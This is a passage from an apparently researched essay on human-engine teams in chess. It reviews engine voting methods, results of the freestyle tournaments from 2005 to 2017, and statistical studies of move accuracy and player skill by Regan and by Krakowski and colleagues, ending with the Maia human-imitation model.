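Spoerer, Ikeda and colleagues (2014), in *Further Investigations of 3-Member Simple Majority Voting for Chess*, found that Stockfish, TogaII and Bobcat voting together were stronger than the strongest of the three alone. Copies of a single engine can also gain from voting. Sirivichayakul (2019), in *Group Performance on Computer Games in Chess and Checkers*, had groups of 3 to 12 copies of Stockfish play against a single copy, with 1,000 games for each group size. Results generally improved with group size, but unevenly, with peaks at 6 and 12 copies. Each copy searched only 11 half-moves deep, so the result may not hold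 for the much deeper searches used in serious play.

A simple vote leaves out knowledge of which engine to trust in which position, the knowledge that ZackS and Nielsen valued most. Programmers can supply some of it. In *An Influence of Player's Ballot-Weight Changing in Consultation Algorithm*, Touma, Endo and colleagues (2013) changed the weight of each shogi program's vote during a game, based on the program's evaluations and the moves the group had selected so far.

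Helfenstein, Czech and colleagues (2024), in *Checkmating One, by Using Many*, trained separate neural networks for the opening, middlegame and endgame. A fixed rule selects the network based on factors such as the number of pieces left. With the best training method, the system gained an average of 122 Elo points over a single network, which corresponds to scoring about 67 points in 100 games against it. Only one network evaluates each position, so the gain did not come from running several at once. The system remained weaker than Stockfish, and its three phases are much broader categories than "pawn endings seen from far away" or "pawn pushes against a castled king".

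### Letting software widen the search

Engines can show several lines at once, as Nielsen's second computer did, but they may still not search deeply into a move that seems to lose a piece. A team can also run many copies of an engine and add different random numbers to each copy's evaluations. The copies then favour different lines, and one may explore a move that the others discard. Obata, Hoki and Ito (2010), in *A discussion on efficiency of consultation method with pseudo-random number*, suggest that voting among such copies works like a simplified form of B* or conspiracy-number search. These methods direct the search towards lines where a changed evaluation could change the choice of move.

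If the copies vote and only one has found the winning idea, the others will outvote it. *Optimistic Selection Rule Better Than Majority Voting System* (2010) proposes playing the move of the copy with the highest score instead. That would favour a discovery like 12.Bd3, but also any copy that has overestimated its position. Small random changes may also never lead an engine to a move that appears to lose a piece. Edwards examined 12.Bd3 because he recognised a familiar attack.

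*Diversifying AI* describes AZ_db, a system that trains one neural network to represent a varied team of AlphaZero players. During training, all but one of the players receive an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The best single player was 30 Elo stronger than the ordinary AlphaZero. Because different players were better in different openings, choosing automatically among them raised the advantage to 50 Elo, which corresponds to scoring about 57 points in 100 games.

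Adding more members to a team doesn't always help. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) combines chess language models, each trained to play like a particular grandmaster. The system played best with two models active at a time and steadily worse with more. Its opponents were Stockfish at low skill levels, so the result is little evidence about top engines.

AZ_db's puzzle tests separate finding a good move from choosing it. One measure counts a puzzle as solved if any player on the AZ_db team finds the answer. The team did well on this measure, but it can't choose moves this way in a real game because it would have to know the answer in advance. It has to rely on its own evaluations instead. Using these, it chose many of the correct solutions, but it can still miss the right move if all its players make the same evaluation error.

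## Results of the freestyle tournaments, 2005 to 2014

In freestyle tournaments, teams and unattended engines played in one field, under the same clock and for the same prizes, so their results can be compared, which was not possible in León. The main series was the PAL/CSS tournaments. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a study of the moves in these games, reports eight of them between 2005 and 2008. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi paid the prizes, the German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele* (CSS) ran the events, and ChessBase's online server hosted them. PAL was also developing Hydra, which took part.

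### Format and winners

Entrants usually played a main event of eight or nine rounds against opponents with similar scores. The top eight or ten then advanced to a final, which was a knockout in 2005 and a round-robin in later events. The first winner received $10,000 from a prize fund of $20,000. Later prize funds were $16,000, with $8,000 and eventually $7,000 for first place.

| Event | Minutes per game + seconds per move | Winner | People and engines |
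|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, June 2005 | 60 + 15 | ZackS | Two amateurs; Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger on three PCs |
| 2nd, April 2006 | 45 + 5 | Zor_champ | Hydra on 64 processors; human role unclear |
| 3rd, July 2006 | 60 + 15 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, with a grandmaster and another international master |
| 4th, October 2006 | 60 + 30 in the final | Xakru | Two strong correspondence players; Rybka, Shredder and Loop on up to four PCs |
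| 5th, March 2007 | 60 + 15 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen; Rybka on two machines |
| 6th, June 2007 | 60 + 15 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, both international masters |
| 7th, September 2007 | 90 + 30 (as planned) | Anson Williams | A telecommunications engineer with no over-the-board rating |
| 8th, April 2008 | 60 + 15 | Runner-up: Uwe Märtens | Märtens entered as Regina H-Milch |

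In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) names the runner-up of the eighth event but not the winner. ChessBase reported that neither Rajlich nor Williams had reached the final.

### The amateurs' win in 2005

The first event opened with a qualifier for untitled players. ZackS, the team of Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with 6 points out of 7 in a field of 48. Eleven qualifiers then joined grandmasters, international masters and leading computer teams in a main event with 43 entrants. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), ZackS finished first again with 6.5 out of 8, a point ahead of the field.

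In the knockout rounds ZackS beat international master Jörg Blauert and then grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, both working with computers. It then won 2.5–1.5 against its last opponents, grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives Stephen's rating as 1398, slightly higher than the team's own figure. By the Elo formula, even Cramton, at 1685, would score only about one point in 110 games against a 2500-rated grandmaster if neither had a computer. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping, which he denied.

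Neither Hydra machine reached the quarter-finals. The 16-processor version played unattended and scored 3.5 out of 8. The 32-processor version had some human input and scored 4. Its operators had installed new software two days before the start and not fully tested it, which they said affected its results.

One unattended engine, a four-processor server called Dieb Fritz, reached the last eight and then lost to Kosyrev. In a game published in ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), Kosyrev exchanged pieces until the engine had a bishop stuck behind its own pawns, and won the ending. The commentator thought only a person could have planned this as early as move 17.

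After the quarter-finals, ChessBase concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess player on the planet. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, which ChessBase took as evidence that the combination generally beat far better hardware. But titled players also made up much of the field. About 32 of the 43 entrants had gone straight into the main event, mostly because they had titles, and six of them (19%) reached the quarter-finals. So did two of the eleven qualifiers (18%), ZackS and Dieb Fritz.

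### Engines that qualified alone

Unattended engines did much better the next year. Vigi Varkey, a programmer unknown in chess, signed up for the second event shortly before it began and left Rybka 1.1 to play by itself on a single Pentium PC. Nickel reported that it scored 7.5 out of 8 and won the main event by a point and a half, in a field of 146 that included 11 grandmasters. Only two of about thirty titled players reached the final.

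Varkey's entry did not repeat this in the final. A later rating list shows it scoring 70% from 15 games, or 10.5 points. If it played in no other events, it scored 3 out of 7 in the final.

The share of unattended engines among the finalists varied widely from one event to the next:

| Event | Unattended entries in the main event | Unattended entries among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd (2006) | 24 of 146, with 25 others switching during play | 4 of 8 |
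| 3rd (2006) | About 30 of more than 100 | None of 8 |
| 4th (2006) | 30–50%, by Nielsen's estimate | 2 of 10 |
| 6th (2007) | About half of 112 | 5 of 10 |

In the second event, one in six unattended entries reached the final, compared with about one in thirty of the rest. Nickel wondered whether the faster time limit had favoured the engines. The choice of engine may also have mattered. Rybka was new, and most unattended entries used it, while Nickel assumed that most human-led teams were still using Fritz and Shredder. The event largely compared Rybka alone with people using weaker engines.

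The organisers went back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds for the third event, and no unattended engine reached the final. Three reached the tie-breaks, and Nickel thought a different outcome had been equally possible. The sixth event had the same time limit, but unattended engines took half the places in the final, in line with their share of the entries, so by then human control gave no visible advantage in qualifying.

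A human-led team may not have won every event. Zor_champ, which won in 2006, had been the name of the unattended Hydra machine in 2005. The report before the 2006 final counted four unattended engines among the eight finalists. That count is right only if it includes Zor_champ, because Nickel described four of the other seven finalists as human-led. However, Nickel (2007) wrote in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that an engine-only player might soon become champion "for the first time", so he must have believed that a person had played some part in Zor_champ's win.

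In the fourth final, Jazzled and Nebula, two unattended copies of Rybka, each scored 5 out of 9 and shared third place, while Zor_champ finished last. *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (Nickel, 2006) called the result a clear but lucky dominance of skilful teams over engines. The game results barely support "clear", because Jazzled and Nebula took 9 points out of 16 from the other eight finalists. Nebula lost its last game, and a win would have tied it with Xakru for first place.

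Nielsen, the runner-up, thought that an engine with a good opening book and strong hardware could reach at least an average level in these events, but that the top places usually required more than that. He also thought he would have had little chance in the final without the computer Rajlich had lent him.

Rajlich's own two titles don't show how much the human contributed. He knew Rybka better than anyone, and his 2006 team included the grandmaster Michal Krasenkow. Nickel (2006), in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, credited the team's brilliant positional ideas rather than its hardware. But nobody entered the same setup without him, so his results don't show how much was due to good play and how much to a well-prepared engine.

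### Mission Control

In June 2007 Sujay Jagannathan entered Rybka, running on 32 processors, under the name Mission Control. It played unattended and won the main event with 6.5 out of 8, without losing a game. Three weeks later it scored 4 out of 9 in the final and came sixth.

Mission Control's first opponent there was Flyingfatman, a team led by the English IT expert Nick Carlin. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes how Carlin's team, playing White, led the engine into a sharp, fashionable line of the Sicilian Defence. On move 21 White castled, a fairly new move that was not in Mission Control's opening book. The engine kept playing quickly when it needed more time to calculate. Four moves later White sacrificed a rook, and Mission Control spent 11 minutes calculating, moved its king and resigned. In the winning line White gives up a rook for a knight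 on move 30, which Nickel believed was too far ahead for the engine to calculate when it could still have chosen differently.

The finalists knew whom they would face and could prepare, an advantage Mission Control's opponents did not have in the main event. Nickel played it in the fifth round without knowing whether he was facing an engine or a team. Blauert tried the same opening against it later in the final, but the engine chose a different 17th move and drew.

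Rajlich won the final with 6 points, followed by three entries with 5.5, all of which Nickel counted as human-led. He wrote that human-led teams dominated the final, but one of them, Klosterfrau, was under human control in only two of its nine games. Its operator, the international master Dennis Breder, left the other seven to the engine. The four entries that had qualified unattended and that Nickel doesn't report as switching to human control scored 8.5 points out of 24 against the other six. Those six included Klosterfrau, so some of the 24 games were between two engines.

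Jagannathan had also taken his 32-processor machine to the fifth final, where it played under human control as Hercules01 and finished last with 2 out of 9. He blamed engine bugs, disconnections and a faulty opening book, so the comparison is weak evidence of his skill, but it does show how many points a team could lose to technical problems.

### Kasparov's conclusion

In his 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov argued from the 2005 tournament that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat a powerful computer on its own. More surprisingly, he argued, they could also beat strong players who had a machine but a worse process. He thought Cramton and Stephen's skill in directing their computers had made up for their opponents' better chess understanding and faster hardware.

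The final is weak evidence for this. If two equally strong teams draw half their games, each has about a 36% chance of scoring at least 2.5 out of 4. Kasparov also picked ZackS as his example after the event, and the winner of a large tournament has usually had some luck.

ZackS was still almost certainly better than the average entrant. It had scored 12.5 out of 15 before the knockout rounds. On the same assumptions, an average entrant would do that well about once in 6,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one of the 48 original entrants would is below 1%.

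Their later results suggest they were good but not exceptional. In July 2007, after 65 games, they were rated 2616 on Nickel's list of freestyle players, 33rd out of 118. Rajlich was 124 points higher, which gives him an expected score of 67% against them. They were slightly above the grandmasters Yuri Solodovnichenko (2576), Tony Kosten (2560) and Petr Hába (2560), though gaps that small could be due to chance. Cramton also reached the final of the eighth event under another name. For several years, two club players could therefore compete with grandmasters who had engines, so this part of Kasparov's conclusion holds up fairly well.

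The claim about powerful computers has weaker support. Hydra's two versions together scored 7.5 out of 16, and the larger one had both human help and untested software. Nine months later, a single PC running Rybka finished ahead of nearly 100 human-led teams. A good process may have been enough to beat a strong machine in 2005, but it was no longer reliably enough in 2006.

Nobody measured the teams' processes. Kasparov inferred that the grandmasters' process was worse largely from their loss, which other differences could have caused. ChessBase's report on the final lists ZackS's three computers and four engines but gives no such details for Dobrov's side, which also had computers. "Weak human" is also a misleading description of Stephen, a statistician who was weak at ordinary chess but said he had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server. A fair test would give several teams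 identical hardware and engines and vary only how they used them.

Others objected to applying the lesson beyond chess. The economist Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over* used freestyle chess teams as a model for work with intelligent machines. In a discussion of avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), a reader remarked that lessons from games with full information and limited options don't generalise easily to other human activities. The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov should not have told people to generalise from such games. Gwern expected humans to become a liability in freestyle teams within about ten years.

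### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The largest later test was an invitational on the InfinityChess server, from February to April 2014. Thirty entrants played each other once, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move, for $20,000 in prizes. Before every round, they could decide whether to play the game themselves or leave it to an engine. Sixteen always played their own games, nine usually did, and two relied entirely on engines.

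Nickel, who directed the event, published the score between the two groups after 18 of the 29 rounds. In 96 games, human-led entries had 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses, a score of 53.5–42.5 (55.7%) and a lead of about 40 Elo points. However, they had White in 54 of the games, and giving both colours equal weight reduces the lead to about 31 Elo points. The margin of error on 96 games is over 40 Elo points, so the result is compatible with a moderate human contribution or with none.

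Almost all of the teams' advantage came with the white pieces. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, and 20 of their 24 wins were with White. Nickel concluded that they gained mainly by exploiting an advantage from the opening, and that their lead almost vanished when they didn't get one.

The score also depended on which engine they faced.

| Unattended engine | Games against human-led entries | Engine's points |
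|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 21 |
| Cryptic | 30 | 15 |
| Houdini | 13 | 4 |
| Komodo | 5 | 2.5 |

Two entrants from Abu Dhabi, including the 2006 champion, Zorchamp, ran a private engine called Cryptic on very powerful computers. The teams did not outscore Cryptic, but they scored 38.5 out of 66 against the other engines, a lead of about 58 Elo points. Some of this lead could have come from better hardware or opening books rather than better decisions during the game.

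Nickel's report also includes a win that a human-led team missed. In round 9 Erdogan Günes, playing Black against William Fuller, could have continued his attack with a queen check on move 34. Several engines rated the check as no better than a draw, and Günes trusted them and exchanged queens. The game was soon equal. The check wins because of a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears about ten moves later. In tests afterwards, Houdini took 80 minutes to show even a tiny advantage for Black, while Stockfish found the move in about three. When the testers first played two more moves of the line, Stockfish found the sacrifice in half a minute. Fuller had noticed the danger during the game, while watching the engine Komodo analyse the check.

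Anson Williams's team Intagrand won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 out of 29, a point ahead of Maximus (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Intagrand had four members, while Alvin Alcala of the Philippines played alone as Maximus (Ang, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, 2014). Because so few entrants relied only on engines, it is unsurprising that human-led entries took the top places. The direct score between the two groups is better evidence of the value of human direction.

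### Nakamura against Stockfish

In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's ten highest-rated players, played four games against Stockfish 5. In the first two he could consult an older version of Rybka. In the other two he had no engine, but he had White and Stockfish started a pawn down. Stockfish played without its opening book or endgame tablebases. It won each pair of games 1.5–0.5, for a total of 3–1.

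This match, which people sometimes cite as proof that human-engine teams were obsolete, included only two games with such a team, and the team's engine was much weaker than the one it faced. Those games suggest that even a top grandmaster couldn't make up for an outdated engine, but not whether he would have added anything to Stockfish. Nakamura may also have been a poor choice for the experiment. He had entered the second freestyle tournament in 2006 and failed to reach the final. Cowen, as quoted in an article by the health-care company Optum, attributed Nakamura's weak freestyle results to too little trust in the machines.

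### The 2017 tournament

InfinityChess held another large mixed event in 2017, again with $20,000 in prizes. By then it was very hard to win a game. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a series of posts on a computer-chess forum, the participant Ozymandias (2017) put the draw rate at 89%, compared with 67% in the 2014 event. In his table after 20 rounds, two unattended engines, Zor and Soloman, led with 11.5 points each. Three human-led entries and another engine had 11 each.

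Ozymandias corrected the official results for disconnections and obvious slips, and labelled each entry by how it played. Games within a group always average half a point per entry, so adding up his figures for each group shows how human-led entries and engines scored against each other. Human-led entries lost six more of these games than they won, which left them three points short of an even score. Two weak human-led entrants, who scored 6.5 and 6 points from 18 games each, were together 5.5 points short of even. That is more than the whole group's shortfall, so the total is little evidence of what a strong player could add.

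The leaders' results also call for caution. Zor had played two opponents rated more than 200 points below it, and the second repeated the first one's losing line up to move 26. In the forum thread *$20,000 ICUC*, Thomas Zipproth, who built an opening book for engines, said that most wins came from book errors or from games against a small group of weak entrants. Ozymandias still believed that a person with an engine played slightly better than an engine alone, but he called the difference negligible and the choice between them a matter of style.

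The 2017 event appears to have been the last large tournament in which both human-led teams and unattended engines competed. InfinityChess later suspended its site, according to the forum signature of the server's administrator, Kevin Plant.

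## What studies of moves and ratings show

A tournament game gives a single result, and in the later freestyle events that result was usually a draw. But each side makes dozens of moves in a game, so a study that scores every move has far more data. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master, scored the moves played in the PAL/CSS tournaments. Three management researchers instead followed the same players through events with and without engines.

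### Scoring moves with an engine

For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan had Stockfish 4 analyse each position to a depth of 19 half-moves and compared its choice with the move the entrant played. He grouped the moves into performances, each made up of at least 100 moves from one entrant's games in one event. The eight freestyle tournaments supplied 850 performances. Engine-only play from the same years supplied 849, about half of them from computer championships and similar competitions. The rest came from long matches run by CEGT, an engine-testing group. Regan divided these matches into ten-game segments.

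He ranked the performances on three measures. Agreement is the percentage of moves that match the judging engine's first choice. Raw error is the average, over all moves, of

v(best) − v(played)

where v(best) is the judge's evaluation of its own choice, in pawns, and v(played) is its evaluation of the move the entrant chose. Scaled error reduces each loss when one side already has a clear advantage. Regan left out positions where that advantage exceeded 3 pawns.

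The reason for scaling is that the same loss costs less in a lopsided position. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, fitted a curve to games between humans, judged by a slightly later Stockfish. If v is the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn for the player about to move, that player's expected score is

0.9837 / (1 + 1.03457 × e^(−0.0078v))

By this formula, a player whose position drops from +0.50 to 0.00 loses about 9.5 points per 100 games, while one whose position drops from +3.00 to +2.50 loses only 3.7. Players also make larger raw errors in lopsided positions, and this tendency is much stronger in humans than in engines.

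Agreement and error can rank two players in opposite orders, as an invented example shows:

| Player | Moves matching the judge | Loss on the other moves | Average raw error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 10 | 0.30 on one move, nothing on two | 0.030 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 0.02 on each of five moves | 0.010 |

Player A agrees with the judge more often, but player B's errors are a third the size.

Regan's results differed by measure in much the same way. The two groups were almost equal in size, so if they had played equally well, each would have taken about half of the top places. Ranked by agreement, freestyle performances took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by raw and scaled error, they took slightly less than half of the top places.

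### Why agreement favoured the freestyle entrants

Some positions make agreement with the judge easy. If a player must recapture a queen, nearly everyone will choose the same move. In a quiet position with six reasonable moves, a strong player may often differ from the judge and lose nothing.

Regan and colleagues measured this difference by analysing 129 games from the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth freestyle tournaments and 84 CEGT games between seven leading engines of the time. They used a statistical model to estimate how often a player of a given strength would match the judge in each set. A player rated 3050 would match it in 65.0% of the freestyle positions and 59.5% of the engine-only positions. When they excluded everything after move 60, the gap narrowed, with estimates of 65.7% and 62.2%.

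A gap of five or six percentage points is enough to give one group most of the top 100 places, even if skill is equal. Freestyle's lead on agreement is therefore mainly evidence of the kind of game the entrants played. Regan and colleagues concluded that people who used engines steered their games to a crisis earlier than engines playing alone did. That differs from Edwards's advice to keep the pieces on and manoeuvre, but he had far more time for each move.

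Performance length also affects the rankings. Percentages based on fewer moves vary more by chance, so short performances are overrepresented at both ends. In the finals, each freestyle entrant had about 37 analysed moves per game, or about 300 over an eight-round event. Each engine in the CEGT games had about 56 per game, or about 560 over a ten-game segment. If every entrant had a true agreement rate of 60%, and all the engine performances were as long as the CEGT segments, freestyle performances would take about 75 of the top 100 places by chance. Real differences between entrants would weaken this effect. The same effect should have helped freestyle in the error rankings, where it still took fewer than half of the top places.

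Regan attributes that shortfall to the CEGT engines, which made smaller errors than the engines in other computer events. The CEGT engines also had two hours for their first 40 moves, while a freestyle player with 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move had 70 minutes. But each CEGT engine used only one processor core, while many freestyle entrants had several cores or computers.

Some of the 850 freestyle performances were by unattended engines rather than human-engine teams. Regan included the complete tournaments, and unattended engines made up about half of the main event in June 2007. He compared two kinds of event, so any advantage or disadvantage of having a person on the team would look smaller than it was.

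### Ratings for the freestyle finals

The finals allow a comparison that accounts for the difficulty of the positions. *Computer and Human Preference Divergences at Chess* (Regan, 2014) explains how Regan's model turns moves into a rating. The model first finds the skill settings that best reproduce a player's choices, given the judge's evaluation of the alternatives. It then calculates how a player with those settings would do on a set of 8,316 positions that is the same for everyone, and converts the result to the Elo scale.

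| Games | Rating from all moves (95% range) | Rating up to move 60 (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–2008 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| CEGT engines, 2007–2008 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
| Leading engines, November 2013 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

The finalists rated 121 points above the engines of their own time, which corresponds to an expected score of 67%. With the cutoff at move 60, the lead fell to 56 points, for an expected score of 58%. Chance alone would rarely produce even the smaller lead, but the choice of judge makes it hard to interpret.

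That judge was Rybka 3, released a few months after the last tournament. Most of the leading teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, whereas the CEGT games were a round-robin between seven engines, only one of which was Rybka. The finalists could therefore have gained their lead partly by using the engine most like the judge. Regan cautions in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that a rating of this kind "is really measuring similarity to RYBKA 3" and probably stops distinguishing between players before 3100, and the finalists were rated above that. The finalists were also the best entrants from much larger fields, and some had qualified as unattended engines.

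This bias was one reason Regan switched to Stockfish 4 for the larger study. From 2005 to 2008, only an ancestor of that engine, Glaurung, existed, so few entrants could have gained an advantage by resembling it. Regan also changed the sample, from the finals to all entrants, so the weaker result for freestyle doesn't show how much of the finalists' lead came from Rybka.

By November 2013, engines playing alone on personal computers had nearly the same rating as the freestyle finalists of five years earlier. Regan and colleagues concluded that the teams' earlier advantage had disappeared. Their preliminary analysis of the 2014 Freestyle Battle found that human-led games were still more forcing, but possibly no better in quality than games played by contemporary engines alone. Regan told an economics conference in November 2014 that the teams had a marginally better win-loss record but that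 the quality of their play was unclear. This is consistent with the game results in Nickel's report, which show the teams ahead by about 40 Elo points with a similar margin of error.

### What a stronger judge would change

Stockfish 4, running on one processor thread, rarely needed more than 20 seconds to reach depth 19. The entrants had more time and usually more hardware. According to Regan and colleagues, Stockfish 4's successor played within 50 to 100 rating points of 2700 at the same depth. An engine of around that strength was therefore used to evaluate the moves of entrants who, by Regan's other method, played at about 3000 or better.

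Regan argues that the judge only has to be right on average. He compares it to a net that lets most particles through but can still show which of two bodies of water contains more of them. His argument holds if the judge's mistakes affect both groups equally. They may not, because a person helps a team most when the team finds a move that an engine undervalues after a short search, and the judge would then count the team's best decision as an error.

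In the 2014 game between Günes and Fuller, Stockfish needed about three minutes to find the winning check, so an engine given 20 seconds to judge the move that threw away the win might well have approved it. A current engine would correct many such mistakes, but it would also find moves that Stockfish 4 wrongly approved, including unsound human ideas, so a new analysis could shift the result in either direction.

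Even a perfect measure of move accuracy would leave out part of what players try to do. Regan points out that his ratings measure accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems a player sets the opponent. Nielsen looked for positions where only his side could win, and Edwards for positions where the opponent had to find 80 good moves. If the starting position is a draw with best play, such choices don't improve its true value and show up only in the results.

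### What Cowen drew from the data

Tyler Cowen cited Regan's data in a 2013 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *What are humans still good for?*, to support the claim that a skilled person with a computer was stronger than the computer alone. He wrote that human-machine pairs had played a striking percentage of the most accurate games of all time.

Regan had published lists of the 200 best performances he had analysed with Rybka and Houdini, similar to those Cowen saw while writing *Average Is Over*. These lists are weaker evidence for human-engine teams than they appear. Regan noted that they had fewer engine-only games than his freestyle study because he had compiled them for other purposes, so a team could rank high partly because it had few engines to compete with. In the balanced comparison with Stockfish 4, freestyle kept its lead only on agreement, the measure most affected by the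 type of position.

Cowen expected the advantage to shrink. He listed four ways a person could help: directing the search, asking engines to look again where they disagreed, managing time, and preparing traps for an opponent's opening book. He expected better engines to erode all of these except the second. Even that would get harder, he thought, because people would have to look deeper to find serious disagreements and would have more trouble knowing which engine to trust.

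Cowen also passed on a suggestion from an online forum that people no longer added anything in 90-minute games but still did in games played at a day per move. He called the approaching change a flip point, after which adding even the most talented human would leave the team no better or make it worse. He applied the idea to work as well, imagining someone who for thirteen years improves on the results of a program that reads medical scans and then, quite suddenly, can't. He said these propositions needed more systematic testing.

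Five years later, in Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), Cowen answered yes for the time being because of AlphaZero's results, but thought people might contribute again once several such programs disagreed. Kling, in *Computers win the race*, quotes him as writing that the human "now adds absolutely nothing". But AlphaZero's games against Stockfish did not test whether a person could improve on AlphaZero's play.

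### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, studied which skills matter once everyone has an engine. They collected results from the PAL/CSS tournaments, InfinityChess and FICGS, an online correspondence server. They identified 112 players from these results and added those players' conventional tournament games from 2000 to 2017. The players' average Elo rating was just over 1800, and their engines averaged 3155.

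The researchers estimated how a player's rating affected the chances of a win, draw or loss, allowing for the opponent's rating, colour, time limit, year and other factors. In conventional games, an extra 183 points (one standard deviation of the players' ratings) raised the chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16.

Their coefficients also give the change in the ratio of wins to draws and of losses to draws, which is easier to compare across formats:

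| | Conventional games | Human-engine teams | Engine-only games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main regression | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length in half-moves | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Wins per draw, with 183 more Elo points | +140% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Losses per draw, with 183 more Elo points | −52% | −15% | No clear effect |

Chess skill clearly stopped helping players win once they had engines. Krakowski and colleagues also call its remaining effect on losses negligible, and their separate Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against any effect large enough to matter. "Negligible" may be slightly too strong. In team games, 183 extra rating points lowered the chance of losing by about 2 percentage points, compared with 16 percentage points in conventional chess. When the researchers also controlled for engine strength,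 which reduced the sample to 499 games, the same rating difference lowered the ratio of losses to draws by about 25%. Chess knowledge may still have helped people avoid a few bad decisions.

Engines mainly removed mistakes. The researchers used Stockfish 10 to count unusually good and unusually bad moves. After adjustment for other factors, players in team games made bad moves at 16% of the rate in conventional games and good moves at 42%. This fits the longer games and the rise in draws. But the engine-only events in the sample all took place between 2014 and 2016, whereas the team events began in 2005, so some of the increase from 54% to 77% may be due to stronger engines rather than to removing the human.

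### Skill at working with engines

Players still differed in their results after chess skill had lost most of its value. Krakowski and colleagues gave each player a score for skill at working with engines, based on earlier results in the same format. In engine-only events, this was skill at choosing and configuring the engine. Players who scored one standard deviation higher were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a team game, about a third of the effect of chess skill in conventional games. In engine-only games, they were not clearly more likely to win, but they were a reported 8.4 points less likely to lose.

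The result for team games is fairly solid. It held when the researchers allowed for the number of games a player had already played. They also worried that predicting future results from past ones might be circular, so they tried using the number of different engines a player had used, which did not depend on results. Players who had used more engines lost fewer team games.

The evidence for the result in engine-only games is much weaker. Because 77% of the 122 games were drawn, only about 28 had a winner. The model had to use these to estimate the effects of about a dozen factors, as well as differences between years and national federations. The coefficient implies that a player with ten more points of this skill, about half a standard deviation, would have almost 70 times fewer losses per draw. An effect that large is hard to believe and suggests that the model had too few games. The reported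 8.4 points is also uncertain, because multiplying the printed marginal effect by the printed standard deviation gives about 73 points, or 7 if the paper left out a zero. In the 74 games for which the researchers knew the engine's strength, the effect was no longer statistically significant, whether or not the model included that strength.

It is also unclear how much of the measured skill belongs to the person. A player who always brings a faster computer or a better opening book will build up a good record, and the regressions did not include either factor. Engine strength made no detectable difference, but most entrants could obtain a leading engine, so their engines may have varied little in strength.

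Krakowski and colleagues conclude that this new skill is unrelated or even negatively related to chess skill. They found no clear relationship in team games. In engine-only games, a rating 100 points higher was associated with a score about 6 points lower, a third of a standard deviation, but this estimate came from 84 games and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The model compared each player with the same player at other times. It tested whether players got worse at handling engines as their chess ratings rose, so the result doesn't show whether grandmasters were worse at it than club players. Most adults' ratings change little over a few years, which leaves little variation for the comparison.

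The researchers found information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners in their data, and 10 of those had studied computing or data science and worked in the field. Only six had an official chess rating, with an average of 1994. Understanding engines may have helped the winners with computing backgrounds, or people with that background may have been more likely to enter.

Self-selection is a particular concern because the mix of players in team events changed so much. Their average rating fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014. Krakowski and colleagues argue that strong players left because their chess skill no longer gave them an advantage. In 2005 the team events attracted players about as strong as those in the conventional games, and the main findings also held for 2005 to 2008 alone. This partly answers the concern, but it can't show how well strong players who never tried the format,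 or soon gave it up, would have done with practice.

Both studies also predate Stockfish's adoption of a neural network in 2020. The freestyle games in Regan's study ended in 2008, and Krakowski and colleagues collected their data in 2017. Knowing which engine misjudged which positions helped a player more when engines had larger and better-known weaknesses.

Synergy is a team's gain over its better member alone, and a difference in skill between players doesn't measure it. Suppose three people use the same engine, which plays at 3600 on its own, and their teams perform at 3500, 3550 and 3600 because some of them are better at working with it. The best team would be expected to score 64% against the worst, but it is no stronger than the engine alone, and the other two are weaker. Krakowski and colleagues compared players with others in the same format, so their results would look the same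 if every team had been 100 points stronger.

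## What simulated human-engine teams show

Measuring what a person adds to an engine takes thousands of games, because the difference may be only a few points in a hundred. No person can play that many under constant conditions, so several research groups have replaced the person with a program that imitates human moves. This also lets them test each team member alone.

### Maia, a stand-in for the human

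*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, the imitation program that most of these studies use. Maia has the same kind of neural network as Leela, but it learned from games between people on the website Lichess. It predicts the move a person would play rather than the best move, and it doesn't search ahead. Its nine versions imitate players rated from 1100 to 1900.

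A weakened engine would be a poor substitute for a human player because it evidently makes different mistakes from a weak person. Versions of Stockfish that searched deeper predicted human moves better than shallower versions at almost every skill level, even for weak players.

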